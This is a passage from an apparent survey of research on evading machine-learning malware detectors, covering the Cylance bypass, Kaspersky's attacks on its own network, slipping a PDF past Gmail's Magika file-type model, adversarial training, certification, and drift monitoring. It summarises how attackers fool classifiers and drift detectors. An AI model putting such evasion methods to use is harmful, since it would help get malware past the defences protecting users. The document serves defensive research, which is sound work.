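Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing without telling Cylance first. Cylance distributed a fix three days later. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) quotes the company as saying that it added checks for tampering to the part of the software that reads files, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence on the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The fix required much more than refitting the old model to new examples, since people had to decide which features attackers could change.

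The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, put the original attack's success rate at about 85%, while Cylance's internal tests found 50%. CERT did not try to determine which figure was right, because attackers could easily find a way to evade the detector at either rate. It expected the fix to block the strings Skylight had used and make it harder for attackers to find similar ones. But it thought attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, and it advised customers to add other layers of protection.

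### Kaspersky's attacks on its own models

Kaspersky ran a similar test on a neural network its researchers built to resemble the one in its own product. They trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, it caught about 60% of the malware in their test collection.

A white-box attack then hid about 89% of the malicious files that the network had caught. Changing only the features that record a file's strings hid 80%, and changing only the statistics of added sections hid 73%. The researchers also looked for a single section that would disguise any file, as the game's strings had done for Cylance. The best one hid only 17%, and a small set of such sections hid 25% to 30%. On this evidence, an attacker would have to tailor the changes to each file.

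These were largely feature-space attacks. The researchers allowed only changes that adding sections and strings to a real file could produce, though they simplified how strings affect the features. They thought this simplification made almost no difference, but they did not report how many working programs evaded detection.

Many antivirus products keep the model on the company's servers and send only a file's features there, but keeping the weights secret gave little protection in a test by Kaspersky's researchers. An attacker can still work out the features from the software on their own computer, scan many files with the product and train stand-in models on the verdicts. The researchers did this with stand-ins that had a different structure and different training files from the original network. Attacks developed on the stand-ins fooled the original about as often as the white-box attack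 had, although they took more steps.

Several published defences did not help. A second network trained on the first one's scores was still easy to fool, as was a network trained on files with random sections and strings added. Another method scored each file several times with random parts of the network switched off, because altered files tended to get less consistent scores. It flagged about half of the altered malware and around 10% of the unaltered malware. The comparison included no harmless files, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the method would cause. Kaspersky also described networks in which additions to a file can only raise its score, like the modified MalConv in the 2019 contest, but gave no results for them.

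Kaspersky says fooling the network would not be enough to get malware past its product, which also monitors running programs, applies other rules and models, and sends doubtful cases to human analysts. This is plausible, but the company reported no attack on the complete product. Kaspersky also attacked DeepQuarantine, a neural network in its anti-spam system that holds back suspicious email, and then added protections, according to a copy of its account on Vulners, a security website.

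### Getting a malicious PDF through Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tested Gmail's malware detection as a complete system. They worked at Google and had the Gmail team's permission. Gmail receives too many attachments to run every malware scanner on each one, so it first compares an attachment with known signatures, then identifies the file type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Gmail mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the wrong scanner may examine it and miss the attack.

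Magika is a neural network that identifies file types. It reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file. Google says that Magika identifies files better than the company's older rules and allowed 11% more files to reach scanners that specialise in malicious documents. Magika's designers warned that it was not built to resist attacks. Google also published the program with the same weights that Gmail used, so anyone could carry out a white-box attack.

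Nasr and colleagues tested Magika on ten files of each of its 113 types. Changing five bytes made it misidentify the type of 90% of the files, when they ignored whether the files would still open. For seven common formats, including PDF, Word, ZIP and JavaScript, they then changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments and names. They misled Magika in 90% of cases by changing up to 13 bytes, and always succeeded by changing more. Even in a file of several megabytes, 13 bytes is almost 1% of what Magika reads.

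The 90% figure is the rate at which the researchers fooled the router, not the share of malware that Gmail delivered. They tested the whole service with one malicious PDF. They chose one that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that signatures would not stop it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it. After they altered the file to mislead Magika and the older file-type checks, Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts.

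Removing the file extension makes the attack less useful to a criminal. The altered PDF still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux that identifies files partly by their contents, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension. The test showed that a malicious file could get through Gmail this way, but it used only one file, so it doesn't measure how often the method would work.

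### Why a new random seed was not enough

The simplest response was to stop using the published weights. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. With a new seed, Google could train an equally accurate model with different weights and keep it private. Nasr and colleagues developed attacks on one such model and tried them on another. Attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% against the model they were developed on.

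But an attacker can train several models, such as ten copies of Magika with different seeds, and look for changes that fool all of them. A change that fools all ten probably exploits a pattern they all learned from the data, such as a few bytes that most PDFs share, rather than an accident of one copy's training. Google's private model will probably have learned the same pattern. As Nasr and colleagues trained more copies, the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

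Attackers could also get around other ways of making the private model different. Changing the network's structure made attacks harder, but an attacker could train stand-ins with many structures. If Google had kept secret exactly which bytes the model read, an attacker with up to 4,096 stand-ins, each reading slightly different parts of the file, could still have succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker could reduce the work by sending test files to the real system to narrow down the positions. Adversarial training helped against small changes, but the model lost too much accuracy when Nasr and colleagues trained it to withstand 15 changed bytes.

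This shows that replacing a model with an equally good one trained on similar data may leave the original's weaknesses in place. None of it was quite narrow retraining, because retraining with a new seed adds no labelled examples.

### Scrambling what the model reads

The defence Google adopted uses part of AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles 16-byte blocks of data with a secret key. The system divides the 1,536 bytes Magika reads into 96 blocks, puts each through a single round of AES, and passes the result to a network trained on data scrambled with the same key. Changing one of those bytes changes several of the values the network receives, in a way the attacker can't predict without the key. The attacker can train stand-in models with other keys, but these learn from differently scrambled data, so a change that fools them is less likely to fool Gmail's version.

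A single round of AES had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file. The network can still recognise file types because identical blocks produce identical output. Further rounds made the data too hard to learn from, and accuracy fell significantly.

To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 stand-in models with different keys and seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded against the protected model only about 20% of the time. The earlier attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 changed bytes, but that attacker had the model's exact weights, so the scrambling accounts for only part of the drop. The attacks on models with new seeds are a fairer comparison, and they came close to the success rate of a direct attack once the attacker had trained enough copies.

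The protection depends on keeping the key and the weights secret. Someone who obtained both could still attack the model directly, and someone who could send it a very large number of test files might also succeed. Changing many bytes at random sometimes fooled it too. Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences, and did not claim to have solved evasion. They say that none of the attacks they described still works on Gmail, but they published no figures for how much malware it delivered before or after the change.

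## Training a detector on simulated attacks

Malware researchers trust adversarial training more than any other defence against evasion, although when Google's researchers used it to try to make Magika withstand 15 changed bytes, it lowered Magika's accuracy too much. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared twelve attacks and four defences, and found that most defences borrowed from image recognition, except adversarial training, worked poorly on malware.

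Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, got a similar result at the security company McAfee. Their detector caught only 30% of the malware they had altered to evade it. After adversarial training it caught 93%, and did no worse on unaltered malware or harmless programs. Compressing the detector's 491 features into 19 worked almost as well on altered malware, but the detector then flagged about a third of harmless programs. They tested the trained detector only against the attack they had trained it on, and warned that it would do worse against others.

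### The training loop

Adversarial training repeats a few steps:

1. Train the detector on ordinary labelled examples.
2. For each malicious example, run a program that searches for the best permitted change, the one most likely to make the current detector call the example harmless.
3. Add the altered examples to the training set, labelled as malicious.
4. Retrain the detector on everything and go back to step 2.
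5. Stop when the search finds no evasion that is not already in the training set.

Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks any message that scores 3 or more. A simulated spammer may add one word to a message that scores 4. Adding "meeting", which has a weight of −2, gets the message through. Retraining the filter on that message raises the weight of "meeting" to 0, so the simulated spammer switches to "invoice", which has a weight of −1.5. After the next round of retraining, no word has a weight below −0.5. The simulated spammer can then lower the score only to 3.5, and training stops. A real spammer can still get through by adding three words that each have a weight of −0.5, because the defender assumed that spammers would add only one word.

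The training set keeps every earlier evasion, which makes it harder for an old trick to start working again, as one did in the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated.

The goal is a detector that makes the fewest serious errors after the attacker has made the best permitted change to every malicious file. Write θ for the detector's weights, *f*(*x*, θ) for its output on a file *x*, and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label. Write *P*(*x*) for all the versions of *x* that the attacker could produce. The defender then looks for

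min over θ of [ Σ *L*(*f*(*x*, θ), harmless) + Σ max over *x*′ in *P*(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′, θ), malicious) ]

where the first sum covers the harmless files and the second covers the malicious ones. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the "max". Mathematicians call this a saddle-point problem, and *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) was an early attempt to train malware detectors this way. Defenders often add the loss on unaltered malware as well, so that the detector doesn't get worse at catching attackers who disguise nothing.

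### What the loop guarantees

This problem is very hard to solve directly, and one earlier method could handle only 10 to 30 features. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) proved in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* that the simple retraining loop still gives a useful guarantee.

When the retraining loop stops, the training set contains the simulated attacker's best reply to the final detector for every malicious example. The detector's total training loss is therefore its loss against that attacker plus its loss on all the other examples. Since the loss on the other examples can't be negative, the training loss is an upper bound on the loss against the attacker, and retraining lowers this bound.

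Suppose the training set starts with 1,000 malicious files and the loop adds 3,000 evasions. If the final detector misses 20 of these 4,000 examples, the simulated attacker can get at most 20 of the original 1,000 files past it.

The guarantee holds only if the defender keeps every added example at full weight and runs the loop until it finishes, which took 5 to 20 rounds in the experiments. If the defender removes some of the added examples to restore the original balance between malicious and harmless ones, the proof no longer applies.

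The simulated attacker must also find the best permitted change every time, which is often too hard to compute. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen proved a weaker bound for a search that sometimes misses the best change. This bound holds with high probability and adds an allowance for those misses. Neither bound covers an attacker who can make changes the defender left out of the simulation, or malware that wasn't in the training set.

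The loop was tested on a public collection of email from the energy company Enron. With 30 features, the loop did nearly as well as the direct method, and it also worked with 2,000. But the simulated spammer changed lists of word frequencies rather than the emails themselves, so these were feature-space attacks.

### Altered feature lists and altered apps

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, asked whether training on feature-space attacks protects a detector from real altered apps. They used Drebin and MaMaDroid, an Android detector that measures how often code in one part of an app calls code in another. They trained some copies on altered feature lists and others on working apps that they had altered, starting from 40 malicious apps in each case. They then altered 100 other malicious apps and counted how many each detector caught:

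| Detector and attack on real apps | No adversarial training | Trained on altered feature lists | Trained on apps altered by the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, function calls and text hidden in the code | 65% | 69% to 80% | 90% |
| Drebin, text in the code encrypted | 80% | 78% to 85% | 92% |
| Drebin, permission requests disguised | 42% | 53% to 55% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid, code moved around the app | 0% | 0% | 96% |

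The ranges cover two ways of altering the feature lists. Training on the altered lists gave Drebin partial protection and MaMaDroid none. With one of the two methods, training made a neural network that used Drebin's features worse, and its detection of apps with disguised permission requests fell from 61% to 50%. Differences of two or three points mean little, since each point is one app. None of the training noticeably harmed performance on unaltered apps.

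The MaMaDroid result arose because the detector had no training examples of the changes that moving code around an app produces. The feature-space attacks used in training picked values at random and changed them, one attack in steps of 0.01 and the other by setting them to their minimum or maximum. Moving code lowers some values and raises others together, in a pattern that depends on how the app is built.

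Feature-space training can still work. Tong and colleagues protected PDF detectors against attacks that used real files by training on altered feature lists, once they stopped the simulated attacker from changing conserved features.

Training on real altered apps has limits too. The last column of the table is a best case, because the detectors were trained and tested on the same attack. Protection against a different attack varied. Training Drebin on apps with disguised permission requests raised its detection of apps with hidden function calls from 65% to 80%. But training on apps with encrypted text did not help against a version of the permission attack that disguised a random selection of requests, and it made the neural network slightly worse at catching both versions of that attack.

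### Restricting changes to what a program could do

*How to Train your Antivirus* describes a way to keep the simulated attacker realistic without building a new program for every attempt. The detector, a neural network from a widely used commercial antivirus product, reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program that edits these reports. It could add any kind of entry and replace most kinds, but it could not remove entries or replace those for the Windows functions that the malware called. If it renamed a file, it had to use the new name throughout the report. The researchers ran 15 rounds of attacks and retrained the detector on the edited reports after each one.

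They then trained a new attacking program from scratch against the finished detector, which is a stricter test than reusing the old attacks. This table shows how often it succeeded, depending on how many edits it could make to a report that had about 1,000 entries on average:

| Detector | Up to 1,000 edits | Up to 2,000 edits | Accuracy on unaltered programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
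| Trained on unrestricted feature changes | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Trained on permitted edits | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The researchers edited the reports directly instead of altering the malware and running it. They estimated that running each altered program for 150 seconds would have stretched the training to about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. They modified the sandbox's monitoring software to show that such changes were possible, and checked a handful of cases by hand.

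The paper also offers a guarantee that a detector withstands a set of permitted edits with probability *p* if the best possible attacker limited to those edits succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. This is close to a definition, and it helps only if the defender has found the best possible attacker. Even if one well-trained attack program has a success rate of 0%, a better attacker might still succeed.

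The choice of permitted edits matters just as much. The researchers ruled out removing entries because an attacker would need to rewrite the program's source code to do so. The person who wrote the malware has that code, though someone who buys or copies the malware may not. The malware in the test also came from only three families, so the accuracy figures may not hold for a more varied collection.

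### Training on raw bytes

Simulating attacks on detectors such as MalConv can take much more computing, because the altered programs must still work. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) used three white-box attacks that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. One moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, another replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and the third appends bytes to the end of the file.

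Rewriting instructions took 74 minutes per file on average, so one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. The team stopped each attack on a training file after a few rounds, fixed slow code and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. Training a detector then took between one and ten days.

They tested the results with full-strength attacks on 100 malicious files. The first three columns show how often each attack succeeded, and the last shows detection of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

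| Training | Moving code | Rewriting instructions | Appending bytes | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| On the same attack, best result | 5% | 6% | 30% | 90% to 95% |
| On all three attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

Training on weaker attacks protected against much longer ones. Training on files enlarged by 1% also gave some protection against attacks that added 5%. But training on larger amounts of appended material reduced detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 17%.

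Training on simulated attacks only partly protected detectors against other attacks. Detectors trained on malware with moved code still missed about 65% of malware with appended bytes. The detector trained on all three attacks caught 49% of malware altered in other ways, such as by renaming and adding sections, compared with 23% for the original detector.

Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, found that training files don't have to work as programs, though the Android results might suggest they do. They altered the files' bytes without checking that the programs still ran. They reported that this cut the strongest attack's success rate from as much as 100% to under 20%, while the detector still caught over 95% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Their method needed 91% less computation on average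 than the earlier one.

The two findings are consistent if the benefit of training depends on whether the simulated changes exploit the same weakness as the real ones. Training on the broken files kept the detector from relying too heavily on a few bytes, the weakness the real attacks exploited. Training on random changes to MaMaDroid's features did not prepare it for moved code. However, the 2024 tests used the same three attacks as before, and the team designed the broken files to imitate them, so the results don't show how well the method would work against a new kind of attack.

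### Detectors with a certificate

Chen and colleagues proved that certain types of change could not get particular malicious PDFs past their detector. *RS-Del* (2023) provides similar proofs, called certificates, for programs that a detector reads as raw bytes. Each certificate covers every change that inserts, deletes or replaces up to a certain number of bytes.

The method makes many copies of a file, deletes bytes at random from each one, classifies each copy with MalConv, and takes a vote. Suppose each byte has a 99% chance of deletion and an attacker replaces ten bytes. All ten are deleted from about 90% of the copies (0.99¹⁰), so those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore change at most about 10% of the votes. If 70% of the copies of the original file were classified as malicious, at least about 60% still are, so the verdict doesn't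 change.

In tests, *RS-Del* could certify some files against up to 128 byte changes without much loss of accuracy. For a 10-kilobyte file, this covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ possible altered files, nearly all of them broken programs. Deleting more bytes strengthens the guarantee but leaves the detector less data, so it makes more mistakes on unaltered files.

The certificate covers a huge number of files, but 128 bytes is a small change for a malware author. The weakest setting Lucas and colleagues used, 1% additions, would add 5,000 bytes to a 500-kilobyte program. *RS-Del* also resisted published attacks that went well beyond 128 bytes, but its guarantee doesn't extend that far. A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict will stay the same, so it doesn't help if the detector already misses a malicious file.

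### What the defender assumes about the attacker

Adversarial training simulates an attacker who tries to get malware classified as harmless by making changes from a set list, sometimes with a penalty for each. The simulated attacker also adapts to every new version of the detector, which makes a large difference. When Lucas and colleagues trained MalConv on randomly moved code, attacks that moved code still succeeded 78% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when they chose the moves to fool the current detector.

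But the model leaves out most of what a defender might want to know, including why someone is spreading malware, how much an infection is worth to them, and when they would give up. It also can't predict a change of method that isn't on its list of permitted changes, such as the move from PDFs to Office files. The search program chooses which one to try next, but people have to decide what goes on the list and notice when it is out of date.

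The loop can use a more detailed model of the attacker if the defender has one. In an earlier experiment, people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen simulated the attacker with a model of how those people went about it. The resulting filter was much better at catching the emails that people had actually altered.

The people were also far less effective than a program that searched for the best disguise, so training against the strongest possible attacker may prepare a filter for stronger attacks than most spammers will attempt. Ten emails are too few to settle this, however, and the participants were not professional spammers. A model of this kind also goes out of date when spammers change their habits, and updating it requires new examples of their spam.

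## Retraining on a schedule and measuring whether it keeps up

Adversarial training covers only the changes a defender has thought of. For everything else, operators mostly rely on retraining at regular intervals. To judge whether that is enough, they need to know how quickly a detector's performance declines and how much of it each update restores. Many published tests could not measure either because researchers had mixed old and new files.

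### Why random splits flatter a detector

In a common test called cross-validation, researchers shuffle their files, divide them into ten parts, train a detector on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until every part has been the test set. Suppose a malware author releases 100 similar variants of one program between March and June. A random split puts about 90 of them in the training set, so the detector is tested on the rest after being trained on near-copies of them. A detector last trained in February would not have been trained on any of the variants. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, call this problem data leakage.

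Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured its effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin and MaMaDroid and reported F1 scores. If *P* is the share of flagged apps that are really malicious, and *R* is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and a perfect detector scores 1.

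| Choice of training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last test resembles real use. If the malicious apps in a collection are older than the harmless ones, a detector can do well just by recognising an app's age, for instance from whether it uses functions added in a later version of Android.

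Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for testing malware classifiers. Every training app must be older than every test app, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. For Android they chose 10%, after finding estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

A test set made up mostly of malware can hide a classifier's decay almost completely. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test sets, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the apps in time order. But a rule that labels every app malicious would score 0.95 on that test set, and only 0.18 on one with 10% malware.

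To sum up a detector's performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score *f* for each of *N* months and take the area under the curve:

AUT = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2, summed over *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

AUT is close to a plain average of the monthly scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, and so do three months at 0.7, so it doesn't show whether a detector is still getting worse. But it can change which detector looks best. In tests on randomly split data, Drebin and a neural network using the same features did about equally well. Over two years without retraining, the network's AUT was 0.64 and Drebin's was 0.58, although Drebin did better in the first few months.

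Some time-ordered tests find a smaller drop. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022) trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps and got scores of 0.92 to 0.95 with time-consistent data, compared with 0.99 when the data wasn't time-consistent. Results also depend on which years are chosen, an effect *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls "temporal luck". In one of its two datasets, every detector did much worse on the 2016–2017 split than on the 2017–2018 split. A single decay curve is therefore weak evidence that one detector ages better than another, and the paper recommends averaging over several splits.

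### What regular retraining restored

Pendlebury and colleagues then updated both detectors every month for two years. In most of the tests they added only the apps about which the detector was least certain, a method called uncertainty sampling:

| Apps labelled each month | Total labels over two years | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
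| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling about 30 apps a month gave Drebin more than half of the benefit of labelling everything. Labelling more than 25% of the apps made almost no further difference. Even full retraining closed only about 70% of the gap between each detector's score without updates and its advertised score in the random test. This retraining was narrow in scope and done under generous conditions. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the paper, likewise found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

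Another remedy, which needed no new labels, was to raise the share of malware in the training set. This increased MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.317 to 0.527, but false positives rose from 274 to 4,160, or roughly 6% of the harmless apps in the test. An operator who looked only at F1 might have considered this an improvement and missed the added false positives.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, followed apps over a longer period. After they trained a detector on one year of data, its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Without updates, a detector missed 38% of malware on average in tests on apps from 2012 to 2018. They compared monthly updates of a simple detector that used uncertainty sampling with a method of their own. This table shows the share of malware that each missed:

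| Labels per month | Apps from 2013–2018: uncertainty sampling | Apps from 2013–2018: new method | Apps from 2020–2021: uncertainty sampling | Apps from 2020–2021: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 15% | 49% | 28% |
| 100 | 15% | 14% | 43% | 27% |
| 200 | 14% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
| 400 | 13% | 8% | 35% | 21% |

All of these detectors flagged fewer than 1% of harmless apps. On the older collection, 200 labels a month cut the share of malware missed from 38% to 9%. On the newer one, the same method still missed more than a quarter of malware, and raising the number of labels from 50 to 200 a month did not help. An operator who had tested only on the older apps would have expected far better protection than the method gave on the newer ones.

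Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues released *BODMAS*, a collection of Windows files with dates and family names, because existing public datasets lacked recent, dated malware and reliable family information. According to the *BODMAS Malware Dataset* page, it contains 77,142 harmless files and 57,293 malicious ones from 581 families, dated August 2019 to September 2020. Chen and colleagues report that uncertainty sampling also worked very well on it. A newer collection, MB-24+, covers Windows malware from March to December 2024. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the families had not appeared in the collection the month before.

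### Labels arrive late

These retraining experiments optimistically assume that corrected labels are available at the time of retraining. Pendlebury's and Chen's teams took their labels from VirusTotal long after the apps had appeared, when antivirus companies had had time to correct their verdicts. A company retraining on new apps has to use early verdicts, which may still be wrong.

Miller and colleagues tested a malware detector on 1.1 million Windows files from 2012 to 2014, retraining it every week. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it caught 92% of malware in a random test, but only 72% when the files were in time order and had only the labels available at the time. Putting the files in time order but keeping the later, corrected labels gave 91%, so in this case ordering the files alone left the test almost as misleading as a random one.

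The delay comes from the antivirus engines, which tend to miss new malware rather than flag harmless files. Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, almost 30% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many. At a false positive rate of 1%, Miller's detector would have caught 84% of malware if it had received corrected labels a week after each file appeared, 80% if they had come after four weeks, and 76% with whatever labels were available.

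Suppose a spammer sends a new spam variant at a steady rate over 48 hours, and the filter misses it until the next update and catches it afterwards. With daily updates, the campaign starts an average of 12 hours before the next update, so about 25% of its mail gets through. With hourly updates, the average wait is half an hour, and about 1% gets through. With weekly updates, about 86% gets through, because most campaigns end before the next update.

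But this assumes that someone labels the first message immediately. If labelling takes 12 hours, daily updates let through about 50% of the mail and hourly updates about 26%. Most of the benefit of hourly updates disappears unless the labels arrive faster too.

Miller and colleagues found that retraining more often than about every two weeks brought diminishing returns. Their test covered all kinds of Windows malware, while the example concerns a campaign that lasts two days, so the two are consistent. An operator has to choose the interval based on how long attacks last and how soon labels arrive.

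### Choosing what experts label

Experts can supply labels sooner, but only for a small share of files. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate by Miller's team that an average company could label about 80 items a day by hand. McAfee was receiving over 300,000 files a day in 2014.

Each week, Miller's system marks a file as malicious if enough antivirus engines flag it or if the system's current model gives it a very high score. It uses those 80 reviews on the most suspicious of the remaining files and marks the rest as harmless. A review therefore changes a training label only if the reviewer finds malware, which is why the system picks suspicious files rather than the ones it is least certain about.

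At a false positive rate of 0.5%, ten reviews a day raised the detection rate from 72% to 77%, and 80 reviews raised it to 89%. When reviewers caught only 90% of the malware they saw and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, the detection rate was still 82%. However, Miller and colleagues simulated the reviewers. Whenever the system asked for a review, they gave it a label from scans made at least eight months later. The test also included only about 1,200 new files a day, so 80 reviews covered nearly 7% of them. Reviewing the same share of McAfee's files would take about 20,000 reviews a day, although Miller and colleagues point out that a company could train on a random sample instead.

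Chen and colleagues chose apps for review by their similarity to earlier ones. Their neural network maps each app to a point. It learns to put malware from the same family very close together, different malware families within a distance *m* of one another, and malware and harmless apps at least 2*m* apart. The system then predicts a new app's label and checks how well it fits those of the app's nearest neighbours. A slightly changed member of a known family lands among other malware, so it needs no review. An app from a new family may land between the malware and the harmless apps, where its neighbours have conflicting labels, so the system sends it to an expert.

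On the older apps, this method reached an F1 score of 0.89 with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method needed 400. The analysts in this experiment were simulated too, and the apps were probably easier to label than those in real use. For 2019 to 2021, the researchers chose malicious apps that more than 15 antivirus engines had flagged and harmless apps that none had flagged. Pendlebury and colleagues also left out the roughly 13% of apps that only one to three engines had flagged. An expert would presumably find such doubtful cases the hardest to label.

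DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, retrained on its own verdicts to avoid relying on experts. Chen and colleagues cite later research showing that its mistakes soon entered its training data and made it worse.

### Noticing that a detector has got worse

A company can't easily tell from its daily alarms that its detector is getting worse. Suppose it scans a million files a day and 1% are harmful. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises 990 false alarms among the 990,000 harmless files. If it catches 95% of the 10,000 harmful files, it misses 500. If detection falls to 80%, it misses 2,000, four times as many. But the false alarms stay at 990, and the share of blocked files that are harmful falls only from 91% to 89%. The total number of blocked files falls by about 14%, which could also happen if attackers sent less malware that day.

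One way to find missed malware is to reject the detector's uncertain verdicts and set those files aside for inspection. Pendlebury and colleagues found that this raised Drebin's AUT from 0.577 to 0.717, about as much as labelling 1% of the apps each month. But it quarantined 10,283 apps, while the labelling method needed only 709 labels. Rejection also made MaMaDroid slightly worse. It only helps if the detector is uncertain about the files it misclassifies, and a detector that has decayed can be confident in its errors.

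Drift detectors look for files that differ from the training data, regardless of the classifier's verdict. One detector, CADE, measures how far a file is from the centre of each known class and compares this with the usual distance for that class. Another, Transcendent, measures how unusual the file would be as a member of the class the classifier chose. Both can rank files for experts to examine.

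But an unusual file isn't always useful to label. When Chen and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier 200 labels a month on the older apps, it missed 22% of malware when they used CADE to choose the apps and 14% when they used uncertainty sampling. CADE often placed new malware families close to harmless apps, so it didn't flag them. Ceschin and colleagues conclude that drift detectors do not work as intended under realistic conditions, and call for new ones that account for delayed labels and the rarity of attacks.

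### Attacks on detectors that adapt

All of these methods try to follow changes in malware, whether or not anyone made the changes to fool the detector. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested AdvDA against changes that were made to fool it. AdvDA is a Windows detector that turns each file into an image and trains a neural network to represent old and new malware in similar ways. They trained it every month on 500 newly labelled files along with malware from March to May 2024, then attacked it using malware from the following month.

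A white-box attack on the feature values succeeded every time in all five months, so monthly updates gave no protection against it. A black-box attack that altered real programs and used only the detector's scores succeeded 13% of the time. The same attack succeeded against MalConv more than 90% of the time, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference largely to AdvDA's image network, which is not very sensitive to small local changes. Updating therefore probably doesn't explain the lower rate. Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector in the study had caught, so the rates are for the files that were easiest to detect.

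Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the feature-space attack to as little as 3.2% and that of the attack on real programs to 5.1%, but only when the training matched the attack. Detectors trained on altered programs still failed every time against the white-box attack, and training on altered feature values did not consistently protect against altered programs. One detector trained on small feature changes withstood changes of that size well, but changes four times as large fooled it 70% of the time at a false positive rate of 2%.

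Li and colleagues also added altered versions of the older malware to the training set. This lowered the attack's success rate on real programs only slightly further, to about 3%. It also reduced detection of unaltered malware by 32% to 44% and lengthened each monthly update from about 15 minutes to more than 18 hours.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) required the attacker's altered malware to fool the classifier and also stay off a list of the 500 most unusual files, which an expert would inspect. In BODMAS, the Windows dataset, the list covered about 8% of the month's files. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and could change only 17 of the 2,381 features, and only by increasing their values.

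Against the classifier alone, larger changes generally worked better. In the Windows data, the attacker's success rate rose from about 78% to between 96% and 100%, depending on which stand-in model the attacker had practised on. When CADE also checked the files, making large changes even larger could reduce the attacker's success. The exaggerated values fooled the classifier but looked unlike anything in the training data, so the file went to the expert. This drop was smaller for an attacker who had practised on a stand-in for the drift detector. Transcendent, which measures distance from the boundary between malicious and harmless files, was less useful against large changes, because a file pushed far onto the harmless side can look like a typical harmless file. Yang and colleagues found that adding more poisoned files also sometimes made a poisoning attack less successful.

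Some defenders monitor whole batches of files instead of ranking individual ones. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made very small white-box changes to the feature values of Windows malware and compared the classifier's scores before and after. The basic attack barely changed their drift measures and went undetected. Penalising large changes reduced the measured drift further, but a penalty meant to keep each batch of altered files similar to the unaltered ones increased it enough to reveal the attack.

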